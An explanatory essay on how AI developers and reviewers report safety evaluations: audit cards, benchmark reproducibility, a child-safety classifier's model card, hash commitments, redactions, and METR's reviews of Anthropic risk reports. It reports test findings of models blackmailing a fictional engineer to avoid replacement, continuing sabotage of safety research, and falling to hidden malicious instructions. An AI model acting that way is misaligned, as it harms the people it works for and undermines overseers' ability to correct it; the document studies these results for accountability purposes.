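Readers who know how a test was run may still wonder whether the testers had a reason to go easy on the model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each report also give the testers' expertise and background, how the developer chose them, who paid them, and what access, time and computing power they had. Testers who had two days with the public version of a model could easily miss something that others would find in a month with the safeguards off. Under the proposal, testers would also state when their results will be out of date and where readers can send corrections.

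Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale of 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 had nothing on selection and pay. Outside testers did no better than developers on this topic, since every report by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI scored zero. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

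A developer could cover most of this in a few sentences: "We chose the testers and paid their employer a fixed fee, whatever they found. Two of the five used to work for us. They had nine days with the final model, without safeguards." Developers have begun to address such matters in their arrangements with testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's November 2026 pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols that include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

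### Comparing results

People checking an evaluation often start by looking for a second measurement of the same thing, but they seldom find one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Tests that several organizations run may be unusually contentious, so this rate may not apply to the results reported by only one party, which nobody else has confirmed.

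The missing settings make such disagreements hard to resolve. Each entry in the collection is a model's result on one benchmark under one scoring rule. Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same test, the outside parties had given 16.6% of these details and the developers had given none.

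The collection includes mathematics and programming tests as well as safety tests, so the figures describe AI benchmarks in general. They also depend on what information reached the database. A setting that a developer mentioned only on page 140 of a system card may count as missing, and a reader in a hurry may not find it either.

Reuel and colleagues built a website that displays each result with warnings about missing settings, sparse documentation, who reported it and whether it can be compared with others. The website also traces scores to their source. For example, it shows that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

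The site offers one view for researchers and another for policy readers, because interviews showed that the two groups needed different details. A researcher might go straight to the prompt settings, while a legislator might only want to know whether anyone besides the developer has run the test. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) had proposed a separate plain-language card for policymakers that companies would adopt voluntarily, following standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two views of one record have an advantage over two documents, because a correction to the record reaches both groups. Two texts that someone has to keep consistent by hand can end up disagreeing, as when Anthropic's June summary gave a different risk rating from the chapter it summarized.

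Even finding the same topic in two documents can be difficult. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names, and information about evaluation under 52. If a campaigner searches a card for "limitations" and finds nothing, the developer may still have described them under another name.

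Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the documentation of 50 AI models for completeness. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, far better than the leading companies did against STREAM. The two exercises covered different documents and measured different things. The Atlas scored how fully a developer had covered a long list of topics, while STREAM tests whether an outsider could interpret a particular result. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence that anyone can check the claims.

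### A card that outsiders praised

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already use software that recognizes copies of images investigators have catalogued, but it can't detect new images. With the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card that describes the classifier's data, training, intended uses and known limitations. ROOST, a partner in the launch that makes free safety software, describes this as the first model card for any classifier of this kind (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

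Several of the people who welcomed the card had asked for one earlier in the year, in the Tech Policy Press article *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. The article listed questions that platform engineers usually could not answer about the available tools, such as how often a tool misses AI-generated images and whether skin tone affects its accuracy. Without those answers, the engineers chose the wrong cutoff for flagging an image and assigned human reviewers to the wrong tasks.

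OpenAI's figures cover some of these questions. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), five outside experts single out the results by race. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) compares the tool with OpenAI's previous one and gives results from three early users (fal, invideo AI and SafetyKit). The second and third columns below suggest how a platform might read these numbers.

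| Figure | What a platform could decide with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old tool and find about as many abusive ones | Whether to switch | How many images it would flag on this platform |
| fal's reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Whether to review those flags first | How many abusive images get a lower score |
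| At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban | How many bans and appeals to prepare for | Whether the other three were false alarms |
| SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children | Whether to use it on a site for animators | How many harmless drawings it flags |
| It detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups | Whether to rely on it without other checks | Why the gap exists |

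Part of the first row is easy to check. If a tool finds the same number of abusive images among 48% fewer flags, each flag is 1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.9 times as likely to be right. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The percentages from the three early users can't be compared because they measure different things.

The racial gap looks larger when restated as misses. Out of 1,000 abusive images in each group, the classifier would miss 387 tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times as many as the 97 to 155 it would miss in each of the other groups. A platform could lower the cutoff so that the classifier misses fewer abusive images of children, but its staff would then have to look at more harmless pictures.

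To plan for that work, a platform needs figures from its own traffic, where abusive images are much rarer than in a test set. In the earlier invented example of software that looks for misuse, only about 8% of flags were right, because misuse was rare. On a test set that was half misuse, about 99% of the same software's flags would be right. ROOST praises OpenAI for explaining in the card why results on a test set can look very different in real use.

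Much is still missing. Nobody had tested the classifier on video, and it does worse on the youngest children. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes of the racial gap and show improvement. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the gap may not closely match skin tone. Other companies publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse.

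Outsiders can't simply rerun the test, because possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. OpenAI got access to images from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives reports of such material. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has begun its own research into how accurate these tools are.

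One of the five experts, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the praise is not entirely disinterested. But they praise OpenAI mainly for publishing a number that makes its product look bad, which they explain companies avoid doing for fear of criticism or lawsuits. A company that publishes nothing won't face headlines about missing 39% of abused Black children. If critics act as if only the company that measured the problem has it, other companies will learn not to publish their results.

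### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

Developers request the classifier under the name "omni-moderation-csam-latest," according to OpenAI's technical documentation. The name does not identify a version. If OpenAI replaced the classifier with a newer one and kept the name, a platform could not tell from the name that the figures in the card might no longer apply.

The model tested is sometimes different from the model released. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version released for public download later ranked 32nd.

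The simplest way to let others check which model was tested is to publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing any part of the file changes the code. On the day of the tests, a developer would calculate hashes of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), its standing instructions and its safeguard settings, and publish them in the system card. The instructions and settings are included because changing them can alter behavior as much as retraining does. An inspector with access to the company's servers could later recalculate the hashes and compare them, but the public couldn't because it doesn't have the files. The inspector would have to check the servers in use, since a company could publish the hash of one model and serve another.

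Hashes can also seal a test plan. The steps are:

1. Before testing, the developer writes down the questions, the scoring rule and the result that would trigger action.
2. It adds a long random string, calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash with the date.
3. After testing, it publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches, the developer did not change the plan after seeing the results.

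Without the random string, someone who knew everything in the plan except a threshold could guess it by trying all 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% until the hash matched. If the questions have to stay secret, an outside reviewer can do step 4 instead of the public. A dishonest developer could still seal ten plans with different thresholds and open only the most convenient one, so developers should number their plans and account for all of them.

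Test records can be sealed in the same way. Each record includes the hash of the one before, and the developer regularly publishes the latest hash. If someone later deletes an embarrassing run, the hashes after it no longer match. This protects a record only after the developer adds it to the chain, so it doesn't help if the developer never recorded the run.

In an escrow arrangement, an independent body keeps a copy of the model, the questions and the records. If a critic disputes a result two years later, that body can rerun the test, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Companies are likely to resist handing over the weights of a leading model, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. One compromise is to run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that signs a statement of which program and model it ran. This hides the questions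 from the developer and the weights from the testers. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have broken into enclaves.

Cryptographers have a method that requires less trust. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the developer's computers produce a mathematical proof that the committed weights generated that answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. If the test results and a customer's reply both come with valid proofs for the same commitment, the same model produced them.

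Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described a system called zkLLM that needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by the standards of leading developers. Proving every reply would be impractical at that speed, but spot checks might be enough. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, an auditor who picked 300 replies at random and demanded proofs would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution, by the same arithmetic as for 300 tests without a failure. The company would have to record its replies before learning which ones the auditor would pick, or it could cheat on the rest.

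Outsiders can sometimes detect a substitution without the company's cooperation. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared replies from 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave measurably different replies. The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

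None of these methods shows whether the test was any good. The questions may have little to do with the real danger, the model may have recognized the test, and the company may have run other tests without reporting them. Even if OpenAI had attached a flawless proof to o3's 59% on the virology test, readers would still have thought the model was no better than its predecessor.

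## Withholding evidence and relying on outside reviewers

SecureBio keeps the questions in its virology test private because advice on rescuing a failed experiment with a virus could also help someone who wants to make a weapon. Developers have similar reasons to cut evidence from the public versions of their safety documents, a practice known as redaction. They often let an outside reviewer see the redacted evidence. Readers have to decide whether the cuts were justified and how much to trust the reviewer.

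### Reasons for redaction

Developers usually give one of four reasons:

- Misuse: the information would help someone cause harm.
- Security: it would help someone break into the company's systems or steal a model.
- Commercial secrecy: it would help a competitor.
- Privacy: it would identify a user or an employee.

These reasons rarely justify removing a whole result. A developer can publish a score and the scoring rule without the questions, or quote a conversation with the names changed.

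Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason to judge, because the company that gives it also profits from it. AI companies often combine it with a safety argument. When Anthropic redacted a METR report on how much AI speeds up the company's research, it said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Publishing a research shortcut could do real harm if it would bring dangerous systems closer. But keeping it secret also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell why the company made the redactions. A developer could at least say which reason applies to each passage it removes.

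### Marking what is missing

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the removed information for five years. Critics probably most want to know whether the developer's conclusion depends on what it removed, but the act does not require the developer to tell them.

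American government agencies have worked under similar rules for decades. When an agency releases a record under the Freedom of Information Act, it generally has to show how much it deleted and cite the legal exemption. In 1973 a federal appeals court went further in *Vaughn v. Rosen* and told the government to provide an itemized index that matched each withheld part to a reason. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for government reports on how agencies managed their staff, and the government had replied in general terms that the reports were exempt. The court recognized that Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen, and that a judge reading them alone would have nobody to point out weaknesses in the government's case.

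An AI developer could do the same in a few sentences. For the invented test of 200 laboratory questions, a notice might read: "We have removed four paragraphs describing the questions because they could help someone make a biological weapon. Our conclusion that the model is not dangerous depends on those paragraphs. Without them, you can tell that the model scored 45%, below our threshold of 50%, but not whether the questions were hard enough. An outside reviewer has read the removed paragraphs, and her opinion is on the next page."

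The second and third sentences of that notice are the hardest to write, because the developer has to reread its argument without the secret evidence and work out what is left of it.

METR has published some useful examples of how to explain redactions. When a reader asked what OpenAI had removed from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states at the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader who sees no note beside a claim can therefore assume that METR did not need redacted information to support it.

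A document can also omit evidence without any redactions. The chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no formal redactions but relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers who saw no redactions might have assumed they were seeing everything. Developers should mark omitted evidence as a redaction whenever an argument uses it.

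### METR's first three reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. The report, a pilot by Bowman and colleagues, assessed the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

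METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Some of the unpublished information showed how much effective computing power had grown from one Anthropic model to the next. The argument relied partly on new models resembling older ones, and the public could not check this without that information. METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about the effects of a training method. Both organizations revised their documents during the review. However, METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

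In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, this time using an unredacted version dated February 11. METR again agreed with the overall rating and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognized tests. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

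Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3. METR published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, and advised readers to start with its review of the original. Other reviewers should do the same, because if a developer can correct its mistakes in private and publish only the final review, readers will think its first draft was better than it was.

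The third review, in May, was the harshest. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Much of its evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk, because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. And Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal, with dangerous results, long before it could do all of the work.

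METR also found that one person had not answered a question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no." The effect on the result was probably tiny. If all 16 people in a survey said no, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share who would say yes at 3/16, or 19%. If one of them had not answered, the bound would be 3/15, or 20%. Neither figure is very reassuring. The mistake is more worrying because it raises doubts about how carefully Anthropic had checked its evidence. Only someone with access to the individual answers could have found it.

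METR concluded that the evidence in the chapter was inadequate. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But it accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. Anthropic then prepared changes to the chapter. METR took these into account in an updated review and reached the same verdict.

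A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it without contradiction, but that verdict is easy to misquote. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR says Anthropic's evidence is inadequate" are both true, and a company and its critics will each be tempted to quote only one. A reviewer can prevent this by putting both points in the same sentence, as METR did at the end of its summary.

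METR's agreement in March and May was based partly on the public having used the model without serious trouble. Unreleased models such as Model 2 have no such record, so readers depend much more on the developer's own evidence and on whoever gets to check it.

### The two reviews of autumn 2026

METR reviewed the August 2026 risk report in two parts, under very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, but kept its conclusions.

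METR had taken on that review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. METR got far more access for its next project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether any findings depended significantly on the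 missing material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. It thought AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, but was quite unsure about this too.

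The public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A skeptic with only these numbers could argue that little had changed. METR settled on an estimate of 2 partly because of evidence it was not allowed to show.

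### The dispute over a factor of 2

On the same day, November 5, METR published its review of the chapter on automated research in the August risk report. In the public version of that chapter, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explained that this was relative to how fast the work would go without AI.

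According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR reportedly used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

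Anthropic had also said it would act if progress became twice as fast. Under its safety policy, it crosses a threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and when AI's help with the research could plausibly be the cause. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have thought the company was safely below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

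Suppose the best estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3. Then 2 is only (2 − 1.97) ÷ 0.3 = 0.1 standard errors above the estimate, so the true value has about a 46% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high, so it would have put the chance lower. But even at one in four, a flat "not yet" misleads readers about how sure the company was.

Anthropic might reply that its public sentence was its honest best guess and that the underlying figures were commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity could justify removing the figures, but it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2." Shortening a claim this way does more damage than a visible redaction, because readers don't know that anything is missing. A reviewer with both versions should therefore compare their conclusions line by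 line and state whether the developer expresses the same confidence in public as in private.

METR's own figure of 2 measures how fast the models improved compared with an earlier period, whatever the cause. If the speed doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old rate. So Anthropic's rate of progress could have doubled while AI's contribution was below a factor of 2. A developer that uses one number for both a public claim and a threshold should say exactly what the number compares.

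Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### The evidence METR could not discuss

At the top of its November assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which serves much the same purpose as the index in Vaughn's case. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant place in the text, though some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

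A list like this lets critics see where the public argument is missing evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might slow research down even as the models improve. Anyone who expects a shortage of computing power to end the speedup therefore can't find out how METR dealt with that possibility. Some much weaker evidence stayed in, from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regards this as very loose evidence, but a journalist could easily quote it.

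On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted METR report by December 4. He wanted the company to justify each redaction if it refused, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic did refuse. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

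Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because White's letter explains only why competitors should not see the evidence, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks. In 2018 another Commons committee forced the head of an American software firm, who was visiting London, to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee then published about 250 pages. Anthropic could ask for conditions, such as letting members read the report without taking copies. It could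 also give the itemized reasons Byrne had asked for without revealing the evidence.

### Can a reviewer stand in for public evidence?

Anthropic argues that independent evaluators working inside the company can test its claims against data it is unwilling to publish. OpenAI's embedded pilot is based on the same idea. METR's record gives this argument some support. It found the miscounted survey answer and the difference between the public and private versions of the August report, and it published both findings. Few members of the public would have had the time or skill to find either, even with all the data.

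These questions had fairly clear answers. A competent and honest reviewer can settle for everyone whether someone answered a survey question or whether two versions of a sentence match. The main question in the November assessment was harder to settle. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous. If experts disagree about the same evidence, readers learn much less from one group's conclusion. METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

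For judgments like this, a developer should let at least two reviewers examine the secret evidence separately and publish their conclusions before they discuss them with each other. If the reviewers agree, readers have some reason to think the evidence supports their conclusion, and if they disagree, readers learn that the question is open.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that companies should publish their best internal benchmark scores at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release a model, so that outsiders could follow the trend themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives an idea of what outsiders could do with such figures. Without having seen the unredacted report, Cotra compared METR's public findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded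 on November 6 that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said so four days later, on somewhat different grounds.

Readers can challenge her reasoning by pointing to the sentence or number they doubt, which they can't do with METR's private evidence. But she still had to rely on METR's estimate of how much of the speedup came from AI, which depends partly on redacted evidence. Regular publication would make reviewers less necessary for measuring trends, but outsiders would still need someone inside to explain the causes and to check that the company had published its best scores, not just its most convenient ones.

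The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, rather than simply trust more. She said they need evidence they can assess to do this. She doubted that publishing more information would be enough, because information people can't evaluate may only confuse them. She wanted people who understand the work to judge it independently and report their judgments in a way others could follow. In a 2013 talk she added that people can show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable to those whose trust they want, as a shop does when it promises refunds.

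By that standard, Anthropic gave better evidence of its trustworthiness in November, when METR was free to announce that most of the key evidence was missing, than in October, when Anthropic could have blocked the review. METR earned some trust in May by publishing a verdict that its host must have disliked. Reviewers could also earn trust by making predictions that the public can later check without secret evidence. For instance, if METR forecast how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores would rise over the next six months, readers could later see how good its judgment was.

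### Questions to ask about any reviewer

How developers choose and pay reviewers can greatly affect what the reviewers report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay their own auditors to measure their pollution. In a study of 473 factories published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for about half of them. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment alone.

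METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. But Anthropic decides whether to give METR access again, and a reviewer that depends on that access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR says that several other leading developers have also given it access and free use of their models. Developers can also decline to take part in outside reviews. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September. A body other than the management could choose the reviewer instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not requested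 one for the August report.

A veto can mislead readers even if the published review is completely honest. Suppose a reader gives a company's claim a 50% chance of being right, and a typical reviewer would endorse a correct claim 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. After a single favorable review, the reader should put the chance at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, or 75%.

Now suppose the company quietly hires three such reviewers, who work independently, and publishes one favorable review if it gets any. At least one will endorse a correct claim 99.9% of the time, and a wrong one 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 66% of the time. The same favorable review should then raise the reader's estimate only to

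0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.657) = 0.60, or 60%.

A reader can't tell from the review alone which of these cases applies, so a developer that keeps a veto should list every review it commissioned, including those it did not publish.

Nobody needs technical training to ask the following questions, and a good reviewer will answer them on the first page.

| Question | Answer for METR's November assessment | An answer that should worry readers |
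|---|---|---|
| Access: what did the reviewer see? | Internal data, interviews with staff and the private risk report, but not the unreleased models themselves | Only the document under review |
| Payment: who paid, and who chose the reviewer? | Anthropic paid nothing but provided free use of its models, and it decided whether to let METR in | The developer chose the reviewer, paid the fee and may hire it again |
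| Veto: who could block or cut the review? | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had | The reviewer may not say whether anything is missing |
| Scope: which claim, which models and what date? | How much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, as of October 2026 | "Independently reviewed," with no details |

A review's scope can be out of date before the public reads the review. On November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it was referring to the models Anthropic had on July 15, about 16 weeks earlier. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

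## Writing the summary that most readers will see

Most people never read a review like METR's or the report it assesses. They see a headline, and the journalist who wrote the story may have had time to read only the developer's summary.

### The blackmail test

Probably the best-known result in any system card is on page 27 of the one Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails to read. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

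In one version, the emails said the new system was more capable than Claude but shared Claude's values. Claude resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. It did so more often when the new system seemed to have different values, but Anthropic didn't say how much more often or how many runs there were.

In the next paragraph, Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. Four pages earlier, in its list of main findings, Anthropic had called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit." That doesn't contradict the 84% rate, which Anthropic measured in a scenario it built to produce blackmail, but readers had to work this out for themselves.

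The Decoder's headline, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, could describe a crime against a real person. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opens by saying that the model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it." Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentions in the first line under the headline that the test was fictional. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* puts the 84% in the headline, then tells readers that the number needs context.

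Longer coverage also left out some of the conditions. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) notes that the emails were fictional and that the model started with less drastic efforts. It doesn't mention that the model was told to think about long-term goals and had only two options. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* has an equally alarming headline, but the article includes both of those conditions, as well as the model's preference for ethical methods and the remark about rarity, so a short news story can fit them all.

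Anthropic made it easy to report the 84% figure without its conditions by leaving the two-option design to the next paragraph. It could have written: "In an invented scenario where the model was told to think about its long-term goals and had only two choices, blackmail or being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs." A journalist could still leave out the conditions, but only by cutting the sentence in the middle.

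By June 2026 Anthropic was presenting such tests differently. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports self-preservation as one of eight scores in a chart, averaged over about 2,900 test sessions for each model. A chart like this is unlikely to produce a misleading headline, but the public also learns less from it. The score covers only unprompted self-preservation, so a reader can't tell from it what Mythos 5 would do to the engineer in the 2025 scenario. Anthropic handles a similar problem better elsewhere in the card, where it describes how Fable 5 behaved in a simulated vending business. It first prints the instructions that the testing company, Andon Labs, gave the model, including the warning that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down, so readers can judge how much pressure the model was under.

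### Bad news under a good headline

Simula, which drew attention to the sevenfold increase in continued sabotage, compared the June card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that safety results had worsened in three areas: sabotage of safety research, resistance to hidden malicious instructions, and the handling of self-harm. Anthropic had reported all three, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline." Simula considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

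The summary on the card's third and fourth pages mostly supports this criticism. It doesn't mention the sabotage result. On hidden instructions, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to the two models before it and highlights a record low score on an outside test. But it omits its own test of the model in a web browser, where, with the safeguards in use at the time, attacks succeeded 13 times as often as they did against Opus 4.8. The criticism is weaker on self-harm, because Anthropic does admit to "some regressions" in the summary, though without figures.

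The launch announcement, which far more people read, is even more reassuring. It describes the model's level of misbehavior as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The card's summary adds that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Readers must reach page 53 of the card to learn that Mythos 5 continues sabotage more readily than earlier models, and page 130 to find the rates.

To check whether the alignment chapter was fair, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Claude replied that the draft included every substantive concern it had found, with figures. Claude and Simula could both be right, because Anthropic asked only about the chapter, and a chapter can contain every concern while the summary 95 pages earlier leaves out some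 of the worst. A developer that uses a reviewer, human or AI, should also ask what someone who read only the summary would miss.

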